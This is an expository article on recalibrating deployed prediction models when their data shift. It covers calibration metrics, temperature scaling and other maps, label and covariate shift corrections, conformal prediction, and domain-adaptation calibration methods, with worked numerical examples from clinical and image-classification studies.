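# Recalibrating a deployed model when its data change: what is known about when it helps

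## Calibration, recalibration maps and the kinds of shift

A predictive model usually attaches a probability to its output. A hospital risk score might give a patient a 12% risk of death within thirty days, and an image classifier might give 97% confidence that a picture shows a dog. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and observed frequencies. If the risk score is calibrated, about 12 in 100 of the patients given a 12% risk die within thirty days. Recalibration corrects the probabilities after training by applying a small function to the model's output, without changing the model. Engineers and clinicians use it after deployment, when new patients or pictures no longer resemble the training data and the model's probabilities no longer match outcomes.

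Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition down for a classifier that outputs a class $\hat y$ with confidence $\hat p$. Perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

The probability on the left is taken over a distribution of cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* that calibration is a property of a classifier and a distribution together, so the same classifier can be calibrated on its training data and badly miscalibrated on the data it is later used on. The training distribution is called the source and the later one the target.

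### Good ranking, bad numbers

Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well the scores rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

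The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not on their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk then falls below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

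A deployed model can rank patients well and still overestimate their risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk, checked on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

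A simple adjustment to the scores can improve calibration without changing the c-statistic, which depends only on how the scores rank cases. Replacing each score $p$ with $g(p)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, preserves that ranking but can change the probabilities a great deal. However, if a model gives 0.20 both to a group with a true risk of 0.10 and to a group with a true risk of 0.30, no function of the score can give the two groups different probabilities.

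Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration map for neural networks, keeps the order of the classes within each input, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. With more than two classes, however, it can change the order of confidence between inputs, a point that papers tend to leave out. Suppose one image gets probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another gets (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). At a temperature of one half, the top values become about 0.51 and 0.63, so the second image now ranks above the first. The order of a queue sorted by confidence may therefore change.

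### Measuring the gap

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, define the calibration error of a model $f$ with a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(f) = \left(\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)])^2\big]\right)^{1/2}.$$

Many studies use the absolute gap instead of the squared one and call the result expected calibration error (ECE). A low value of either measure doesn't show that a model is useful. On a set of half dogs and half cats, a model that outputs 0.5 for every image has a calibration error of zero but can't tell the dogs from the cats.

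Two other scores penalise that. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 0 or 1; the log loss charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

The 0.5 forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the dogs and cats, against 0 for a perfect one. The Brier score and log loss differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the event fails to happen after a forecast of 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. Raising the forecast to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier penalty but doubles the log loss. Both scores are proper, which means that in expectation no forecast does better than the true probabilities.

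The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term for how well the scores sort cases. The sorting term depends only on which cases share a score. A strictly increasing map sends different scores to different probabilities, so it leaves those groups unchanged. When an update applies such a map, any change in the expected Brier score is therefore a change in squared calibration error.

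Most machine-learning papers use further apparatus anyway. They sort the test cases into bins by confidence (15 bins of equal width is the habit), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

This estimate can err in both directions. Averaging within a bin lets overestimates cancel underestimates, so wide bins hide error. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error and can lower it. For a recalibrated ImageNet classifier, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but the true error was at least twice that.

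On small samples the opposite problem dominates, and the binned error tends to be too high. The formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance fluctuations in different bins never cancel. If 200 cases are spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds about 13, and where the true probability is one half, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times at this sample size and found that the binned error was systematically large. This bias can also affect the choice of recalibration method. They used each measure to choose among three methods for ten trained image classifiers. The standard binned error led to the same choice as their best reference estimate for 3 of the 10 classifiers, and their own estimator, which adapts the number of bins, did so for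 7.

Using more bins fixes the first problem but worsens the second. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with the best number of bins, the bound on total bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compares many estimators and finds that all are poor on very small samples and that many perform alike on samples larger than 300. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve. If the event is death from an operation that kills 2% of patients, reaching that minimum takes about 10,000 operations. A claimed gain of one point in binned error, measured on a few hundred labels, deserves very little trust unless the Brier score or log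 loss also improves.

### The standard maps

Most recalibration maps work on the log-odds scale, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Below, $p$ is the model's probability, $q$ is the corrected probability, and $z$ is the vector of logits. Logits are the raw scores that a neural network turns into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores.

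| Map | Formula | What it must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept-only | $\mathrm{logit}(q) = \alpha + \mathrm{logit}(p)$ | 1 number, $\alpha$ |
| Temperature scaling | $q = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ | 1 number, $T > 0$ |
| Logistic (Platt) | $\mathrm{logit}(q) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(p)$ | 2 numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ |
| Isotonic regression | $q = g(p)$, with $g$ the non-decreasing step function that minimises $\sum_i (g(p_i)-y_i)^2$ | the places and heights of all steps, at most one step per case |

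The intercept shifts every prediction by the same amount in log-odds, and the slope widens or narrows their spread. In *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017) give the interpretation that clinicians use. A model that already fits has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A negative intercept indicates systematic overprediction, and a slope below 1 means that the original coefficients are too large for the new population, so high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. The ranking of predictions stays the same as long as the slope is positive. Martin and colleagues contrast recalibration with model revision, which re-estimates the weights of individual predictors and can therefore improve discrimination, but requires estimating many more parameters.

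For two classes, temperature scaling is the logistic map with the intercept held at zero and $\beta = 1/T$, so a predicted probability of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at any temperature. Choosing a map therefore means assuming how the probabilities are miscalibrated. A model that overestimates everyone's risk, both above and below 0.50, needs an intercept, while a model whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1 needs a temperature or a slope.

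All the log-odds maps are fitted by minimising the log loss on labelled cases that were not used in training. With a free intercept, the fitted probabilities on those cases add up to exactly the number of observed events. For temperature scaling, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the problem is convex in $1/T$ and has a single solution if the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set and its scores are not all ties. If the model makes no mistakes, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fit drives every confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen on small sets, since a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 20 out of 20 right about 36% of the time. The paper suggests requiring a temperature of at least 1, which prevents the update from making the model more confident.

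Fitting a single number, the temperature, is often enough on the standard benchmarks. Guo and colleagues measured a binned calibration error of 16.53% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.26%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 4.99%. Matrix scaling, which replaces the temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits, raised it to 25.49%. It did worse because it must learn 10,100 numbers for 100 classes, and the validation set held only 5,000 images.

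Isotonic regression is more flexible than the logistic maps, but it needs more labels because the data must determine every step. It can also lose some of the ranking, because it is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, and each flat step turns cases with different scores into ties. Maps with few parameters need fewer labels to settle, but they settle only on the best curve in their family. A map that is linear in log-odds stays linear however much data is used to fit it.

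Guo and colleagues found that on Reuters news articles, a network's calibration error was 0.85% before temperature scaling and 0.91% after. The difference may well be noise, as they grant, but the network had little miscalibration to correct, and recalibrating it brought no improvement. They also assumed throughout that training, validation and test data came from one distribution, an assumption that fails when a deployed model's data change.

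### Three ways for the data to change

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the probability of the outcome given the input stays the same. For example, a clinic may see more patients over seventy as its neighbourhood ages, while the risk for a patient of a given age and blood pressure stays the same.

*Shift Happens* (2021) points out that this kind of shift is harmless to a model of the outcome given the input only if the model outputs the true probability for each input, which real models do not. The earlier model, for example, gives 0.20 both to younger patients with a true risk of 0.10 and to older patients with a true risk of 0.30. With equal numbers of each in the source data, 0.20 is correct on average and the model is calibrated. If the older group grows to 80% of patients, the event rate among patients given 0.20 rises to 0.26, though no patient's risk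 has changed.

In label shift, the outcome classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. In flu season, for example, more of the coughing people in a waiting room have flu, but those with flu have the same symptoms as they would in June. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes a source of label shift that doesn't involve change over time. Developers often overrepresent a rare disease in the training set so that the classes are balanced. If a model is calibrated on a set where half the people are ill and then released where 1% are, its probabilities are wrong from the first day. When it predicts a risk of 0.90, the real risk is about 0.08.

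In conditional shift, often called concept drift, the probability of the outcome given the input changes. For example, as surgical technique improves, a patient of the same age with the same heart and the same operation becomes less likely to die. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes the EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery whose predicted mortality drifted to more than double the observed figure as patients and practices changed. Real shifts can be mixed in this way, and the ratio of expected to observed deaths does not separate the effect of a different set of patients from the effect of better care.

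The distinction matters because each kind of shift calls for different information. Under covariate shift, the old labels remain valid and can be reused by giving each source case an importance weight, the ratio of target to source density at its input, so that cases more common in the target count for more. This requires target inputs but no target labels. Under label shift, it is enough to know the new class frequencies. Conditional shift requires outcomes from the target, because the inputs may look exactly as they did before and cannot reveal the change on their own.

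### Label shift from 10% to 20%, worked through

When the new prevalence is known, correction for label shift is arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives it from Bayes' theorem: multiply the model's probability for each class by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With two classes it is easier to see in odds. If the source prevalence is $\pi_S$ and the target prevalence $\pi_T$,

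$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}.$$

Suppose a model is calibrated where 10% of patients have the disease and then moves to a hospital where 20% do. The source odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 and the target odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the target odds are 2.25 times the source odds. The correction multiplies the odds of each stated probability by 2.25. A stated 0.10 has odds of 0.111, which become 0.25, or a probability of 0.20. A stated 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 2.25, or a probability of 2.25/3.25, about 0.69. A stated 0.90 becomes about 0.95.

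If the model is not recalibrated, staff would expect 100 cases among 1,000 patients with a stated risk of 0.10 but find 200. If they treat only patients with a stated risk above 0.20, they miss everyone with a stated risk between 0.10 and 0.20 whose real risk is now above 0.20.

In the terms of the table, the correction is an intercept-only map with $\alpha = \log 2.25 \approx 0.81$, obtained without labelled patients from the new hospital. A temperature could not have made this correction, because it would have left the 0.50 unchanged. The correction also requires less of the model than covariate shift does. The model must be calibrated at the source, but it need not give the right probability for every individual patient. This is enough because the score is a function of the inputs, so if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the distribution of scores does too, and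 Bayes' theorem applies directly to the score.

The prevalence correction provides no way to test the assumption behind it. In the 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues report on a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that researchers built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. A correction based only on the two prevalences would multiply the odds by about 1.75. But the labelled Innsbruck data showed that the model was already overestimating risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, so the correction would have made its predictions worse. The predictions were also too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. In addition, the new prevalence is often unknown and must be estimated from unlabelled cases or a handful of labels, which introduces further error.

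### A threshold as a calibration parameter

Instead of a probability, some systems output a set, such as "one of these three diagnoses", or an interval, such as "demand between 40 and 55 megawatts". These systems need the right coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside the set or interval. Conformal prediction, reviewed by Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) in *Conformal Prediction*, achieves this under very weak assumptions. The split version, which they call inductive inference, needs only one fitted number.

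Start with any trained model and choose a score $R(x,y)$ that is large when the outcome $y$ looks odd given the input $x$. For a forecast of a quantity, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome will do; for a classifier, one minus the probability it gives to class $y$. Compute the score on $n$ held-out labelled cases. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.10 (convention uses the letter again here; it has nothing to do with the intercept), and set

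$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } R_1,\dots,R_n.$$

For a new input $x$, the prediction set contains every $y$ with $R(x,y) \le \hat q$. With an absolute-error score this is the forecast plus or minus $\hat q$. The guarantee reads

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 held-out cases and an error rate of 10%, the rule picks the 90th smallest score. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 0.90 (ties can only raise this). This proof does not depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model still gets the promised coverage, but with wide intervals. The extra 1 in $n+1$ counts the new case in the ranking. With 8 held-out cases, the rule needs the 9th smallest score, which does not exist, so the only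 set with the promised coverage is the one that contains every possible outcome.

Only the words "equally likely" depend on exchangeability, which means that any reordering of the $n+1$ cases has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, and so do some dependent sequences. A shift generally breaks it, because the new score then comes from a different distribution and its rank is no longer uniform. Suppose that a forecaster's absolute errors follow an exponential distribution and then grow by half. An interval set for 90% coverage now covers about 78%, and the output doesn't show the drop.

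Even without a shift, the coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. For one particular calibration set of 99 cases, long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee also does not apply to each ward separately, so coverage of 95% in one ward and 80% in another half its size would satisfy it.

The fitted threshold and the fitted temperature each consist of a number or two learned from labelled cases on top of a frozen model, and they become outdated for the same reason. Replacing them takes information about the target, and the amount available varies widely. A hospital may have a full year of outcomes. Luo and colleagues use just two figures, the classifier's accuracy and its average confidence on the target data, and adjust the temperature $T$ until the average confidence matches the accuracy. In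 other cases there are no target labels, and the update has to rely on an assumption about the kind of shift. Judging any such update therefore requires knowing which labels it used, which assumptions it relied on for the rest, and whether it outperformed the unchanged model.

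## Image classifiers moved to a new domain without labels

An image classifier often has to work on images that nobody has labelled. When a hospital buys a new scanner, or a wildlife project puts up cameras in another country, the images arrive at once but expert labels take months. The classifier's owner still has labelled images from the source domain and can collect many unlabelled ones from the target domain. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation, and the question for recalibration is whether these two sets of images are enough to choose a new temperature.

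The usual approach, fitting the map on source labels, can leave a model further from calibration on the target than if it had not been recalibrated. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) built an artificial two-class problem in which the source and target points formed differently shaped clouds, and fitted isotonic regression on the source labels. Among source points with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70% and 80% were positive, as calibration requires, but nearly all the target points in the same band were positive.

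### Reusing the source labels

Under covariate shift, importance weights let the owner reuse the source labels. Let $p$ be the source distribution, $q$ the target distribution, and $\ell(x,y;T)$ the log loss on image $x$ with label $y$ at temperature $T$. The best temperature for the target minimises the expected loss under $q$, which seems to require target labels. Pampari and Ermon's derivation removes that requirement:

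$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(x,y;T)\big] &= \iint \ell(x,y;T)\; q(y\mid x)\, q(x)\; dy\, dx \\
&= \iint \ell(x,y;T)\; p(y\mid x)\, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, p(x)\; dy\, dx \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x,y;T)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$, which is exactly what covariate shift allows. It also multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, so every kind of image that occurs in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source. The last line is an average over source images, whose labels the owner has. The weighted temperature is therefore

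$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,y_i;T).$$

The derivation doesn't depend on the log loss or on temperature scaling, so the same weights also work for isotonic regression. When Pampari and Ermon used them on their artificial problem, the probabilities were close to those they got by fitting on target labels. But they had chosen both distributions themselves, so they could compute the weights exactly, which no hospital can do.

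### Six hundred labels that count as 333

Suppose a two-class model assigns 0.85 confidence to images from two groups. It is right on 90% of group A and 60% of group B. In the source domain, A outnumbers B by five to one, and in the target domain the two are equally common.

| Group | Accuracy | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| B | 60% | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3 |

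On the source, accuracy is (5 × 0.90 + 0.60)/6 = 0.85, which matches the stated confidence, so the model is calibrated. On the target, accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75, so the stated confidence is ten points too high.

In a sample of 600 labelled source images, 500 are from A and 100 are from B. The model gets 450 and 60 of them right, respectively. The weighted accuracy is (0.6 × 450 + 3 × 60)/600 = 0.75, which equals the target accuracy even though the calculation uses no target labels. A confidence of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73 and a confidence of 0.75 has log-odds of 1.10, so the weighted fit gives a temperature of about 1.58.

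The correction fixes only the average confidence, because the model still assigns both groups the same confidence. It lowers the expected Brier score on the target from 0.1975 to 0.1875, while a model that gave each group its own probability would score 0.165.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few images now carry much of the total. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

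$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{600^2}{500 \times 0.36 + 100 \times 9} = \frac{360{,}000}{1{,}080} \approx 333.$$

The 600 source labels are equivalent to about 333 target labels. This formula treats every label as equally noisy, but labels from B are noisier because chance has more effect at 60% accuracy than at 90%. The true figure is therefore somewhat lower.

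A loss of nearly half the labels is tolerable, but the loss grows quickly as B becomes rarer in the source. If B made up only 1% of the source and still half of the target, each B image would need a weight of 50, and 600 source labels, six of them from B, would count as about 24. Reweighting cannot correct for the shift if the source contains no images from B.

The example also depends on B's accuracy staying at 60%. If it fell to 40% in the target domain, true accuracy would be 0.65, but the weighted estimate would still be 0.75. There is a proof that unlabelled data are not enough, in general, to estimate accuracy in the target domain.

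### Getting the weights from a classifier

Real images don't come in two tidy groups with known shares, and estimating the density of a photograph directly is hopeless. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, avoid it with a known trick. They train a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If the two kinds are equally common in its training data, the ideal probability it gives to "source" is

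$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \frac{1}{1+w(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}.$$

In the example, the ideal classifier needs no information about the groups. It gives an image from A a probability of 0.625 of being a source image, so the ratio of target to source probability is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. For an image from B, the probability is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

The weights are only as good as this second classifier's probabilities, so it also has to be calibrated, which Park and colleagues do with temperature scaling. Small errors matter most where $g$ is small. Estimating $g$ as 0.20 instead of 0.25 raises the weight from 3 to 4, but estimating it as 0.01 instead of 0.02 raises the weight from 49 to 99. Park and colleagues' theorem bounds the mean squared error of the weights by the classifier's excess squared error times $2(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest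 possible weight. That factor also grows quickly with $U$, and is already 512 for $U = 3$. This worst-case bound is a poor guide to the typical error, but it shows why researchers who work on these methods worry about large weights.

The problem is worse for images because source and target are often easy to tell apart, and fewer source labels remain usable as the shift becomes more obvious. For example, a classifier that perfectly separates source photographs from target sketches gives every photograph a $g$ of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.

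### Learned shared features

Park and colleagues respond by changing the second classifier's input. They train an extra layer on the original network's features so that its output still predicts the class but makes source and target images hard to tell apart. If the training succeeds, no weight is very large. They then use this layer's output to estimate the weights and fit the temperature. Later papers call the method CPCS.

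They tested it on three sets of digit images (MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which shows house numbers photographed in the street) and on pictures of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The table gives the binned calibration error on the target domain for five of the shifts, averaged over ten runs.

| Source → target | Wrong labels | Unchanged model | Source temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with shared features |
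|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 47.4% | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 22.5% | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70.4% | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 70.1% | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

The full method beats the unchanged model in every row. Weighting alone is much less reliable. It is the best of the four from USPS to MNIST, which Park and colleagues attribute to the small shift. From MNIST to SVHN, its error is more than twice that of a plain source temperature. Most source images had weights close to zero in that case, so the fit depended on a few images and the results varied a lot between runs on the same data.

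In the last row, the classifier was wrong on 70% of the Amazon pictures, with an average confidence of about 65%. Temperature scaling on the DSLR labels raised its average confidence to about 96% without changing its accuracy. These averages follow from the table because all of the calibration error in this row is overconfidence. The DSLR validation set held 74 images, and the network probably made too few mistakes on them to keep the fitted temperature from falling too low. Weighting barely helped, since it can't supply the missing mistakes if nearly all the labels agree with the model.

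Using the shared features worked in that case, but the method is no longer a small recalibration map, because a newly trained part of the network produces the confidence while the old classifier produces the label. The last column therefore compares a larger change to the model with fitting a single number.

The theory also has a gap, because covariate shift in the images does not guarantee covariate shift in the learned features. If the extra layer erases whatever distinguishes group A from group B in the worked example, source and target look identical, every weight is 1, and the confidence stays at 0.85 while the accuracy is 0.75. Making the domains look alike keeps the weights small, but it may do so by removing information that the correction needs.

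### Shrinking the weights

In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) try to make the weighted temperature steadier. Their method, TransCal, replaces each estimated weight $\hat w$ with $\hat w^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting it to 0 makes them all 1, which is equivalent to fitting the temperature on unweighted source data.

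In the worked example, $\lambda = 0.5$ turns the weights 0.6 and 3 into 0.77 and 1.73. The effective sample size rises from 333 to 524, but the weighted accuracy becomes 0.81 instead of 0.75, so the corrected confidence is six points too high. The original weights were exactly right, so shrinking them makes the correction worse. When large weights are mostly estimation error, shrinking them can remove more error than it adds.

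It is hard to know which situation applies without target labels. TransCal chooses $\lambda$ and the temperature together by minimising the weighted calibration error on source images. In the worked example, this doesn't give a unique answer, because for every $\lambda$ some temperature brings the weighted error to zero. The bound that motivates the method gives a reason to prefer smaller weights, but no way to check that a given $\lambda$ suits a given target.

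The other addition, a control variate, is on firmer ground. The true weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution. If a random source sample happens to contain 120 images from B instead of 100, the average weight comes out at 1.08, a sign that the sample has too many heavily weighted images. The method uses that known discrepancy to adjust the estimated error. If $u$ is the estimate and $\bar w$ the average weight, the adjusted estimate is

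$$u^{*} = u + \eta\,(\bar w - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,\bar w)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar w)}.$$

With this $\eta$ the variance cannot exceed that of $u$, at least when the covariance is known and not itself an estimate.

Park and colleagues minimised a squared error like the Brier score. Wang and colleagues instead minimise binned calibration error, arguing that the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. This brings back the problems of binning, which are worse on a weighted sample because a bin of 40 images may have an effective sample size of 15.

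### Other places to look for information

Both of these methods take their evidence about the model's mistakes from source images. PseudoCal, a later method, is meant to get this evidence from target images instead. It blends pairs of unlabelled target images, labels each blend with the class that the model predicted for the dominant image, and fits a temperature on the blends as if these pseudo-labels were true labels. The model's predictions for some blends differ from the pseudo-labels, and the method relies on this happening about as often as the model misclassifies real target images. PseudoCal needs no importance weights. However, the pseudo-labels come from the model that is being recalibrated. If it confidently classifies every husky as a wolf, the pseudo-labels repeat the error and the fitted temperature doesn't account for it.

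UTDC estimates only the model's accuracy on the target images, since the model's average confidence can be computed without labels. It then sets the temperature so that average confidence matches the estimated accuracy. If average confidence is 0.85 and estimated accuracy is 0.75, the temperature is chosen to lower average confidence to 0.75. An accuracy estimate that is five points too high therefore leaves the model five points overconfident.

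Labelled data from several source domains would show how the right temperature varies from one domain to the next. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu and colleagues (2022) worked with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as noise. They treated each type of damage at each severity as a domain, 76 in all, and fitted one temperature on the pooled images. That temperature did not work well even on single domains from the pool. In a pooled fit, overconfidence on badly damaged images cancels underconfidence on clean ones, but the errors no longer cancel when the model sees only one kind of image. The method Yu and colleagues propose, later tried on language-model judges as well, learns to predict a temperature from the domain. It needs labelled domains that resemble the one the model will face, which somebody who has just bought a scanner is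 unlikely to have.

In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021), Tomani and colleagues add variety to the source validation images by altering them before fitting an ordinary recalibration map. The map is then fitted to data on which the model makes more mistakes than it would on clean images. How well these mistakes match those under the real shift depends on how closely the alterations resemble it. Density-aware calibration, a later method from the same group, sets a temperature for each image based on its distance from its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. It can therefore lower the confidence for an unfamiliar image without anyone specifying the shift in advance.

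### More accurate and less calibrated

This matters more when the owner also adapts the classifier. Unsupervised domain adaptation mostly means retraining the network so that it labels target images better. Wang and colleagues compared a network trained only on the source with a series of adapted versions, on twelve shifts between collections of pictures of household and office objects. The strongest adaptation method gave higher accuracy than the source-only network, but also higher calibration error.

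Accuracy and calibration error can rise together. If adaptation lifts accuracy from 50% to 60% and average confidence from 70% to 90%, the classifier makes fewer mistakes, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy grows from 20 points to 30. Its Brier score improves only if the gain from fewer mistakes outweighs the loss from worse calibration, so a study that reports only accuracy or only calibration error doesn't show whether the score improved.

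The training signal explains at least some of the overconfidence. Aligning source and target features trains a network to make the two sets of features similar, but it doesn't penalize confident mistakes on target images, because without labels nobody knows which predictions are mistakes. Test-time adaptation, which keeps updating weights after deployment, can have the same problem when it trains the network to make more confident predictions on unlabelled images. This raises confidence by design, but it improves accuracy only if most of the predictions were already right.

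The old temperature doesn't help here because it was fitted to the old network's logits. Pampari and Ermon adapted a small digit classifier from MNIST to USPS, where it reached 70% accuracy but was poorly calibrated both before and after temperature scaling on source labels. A weighted temperature worked nearly as well as one fitted on labelled target images. Park and colleagues had mixed results on the same family of digit sets, so this may not hold in general.

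### Eight natural shifts and 420 models

Most of these experiments used digits, office objects or artificially damaged images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test on shifts that occur in practice.

| Task | Classes | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Some subtypes of each living thing | Other subtypes of the same classes |
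| Entity30 | 30 | Some subtypes of each entity | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| CameLyon | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two others, with different staining |
| CXR | 2 | Chest X-rays from one collection | X-rays from another collection |
| RETINA | 5 | One large set of eye photographs | Two sets from other countries and cameras |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner | Other scanners, and another image type |
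| iCam | 182 | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles, sketches |

For each task they trained six network architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models (five for the medical tasks), which are large networks that others had already trained on broad image collections. They did this with each of five training losses, for a total of 420 models, and compared ten post-hoc calibration methods. These included temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a hybrid of the two, and an energy-based method that gives each image its own temperature. They also combined density-aware calibration with several of the other methods.

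None of the methods used any target images, even unlabelled ones. The study therefore tests calibration maps prepared in advance for an unknown shift, and it doesn't show whether importance weighting works on these tasks.

For networks trained from scratch, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) fell from about 76% on the source to about 39% on the target for Living17, and from nearly 60% to about 16% for DomainNet. After post-hoc calibration, the plots comparing the main methods on Living17 still show a calibration error of roughly 0.16 to 0.24 on the target, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 on the source.

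The methods built specifically for shifts did not stand out. Density-aware calibration helped substantially on the mammograms, made some methods worse on the tissue slides, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 or the chest X-rays. The energy-based method did well, but it also adds some images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. To find out whether the method or the added images were responsible, Roschewitz and colleagues added the same images to the calibration set for the ordinary methods.

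### Why photographs of textures help

The recipe for temperature scaling adds photographs of textures to the labelled source images, about one for every ten, and labels each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. It then fits one temperature on the whole set. The textures were the same for every task, including the X-rays and the tissue slides.

Across the eight tasks, methods that used the textures were the best calibrated on the target domain, by both binned error and Brier score. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as the energy-based method, and the calibration methods did not differ significantly after accounting for the textures. So the benefit seems to come from the extra texture images rather than the more elaborate calibration maps.

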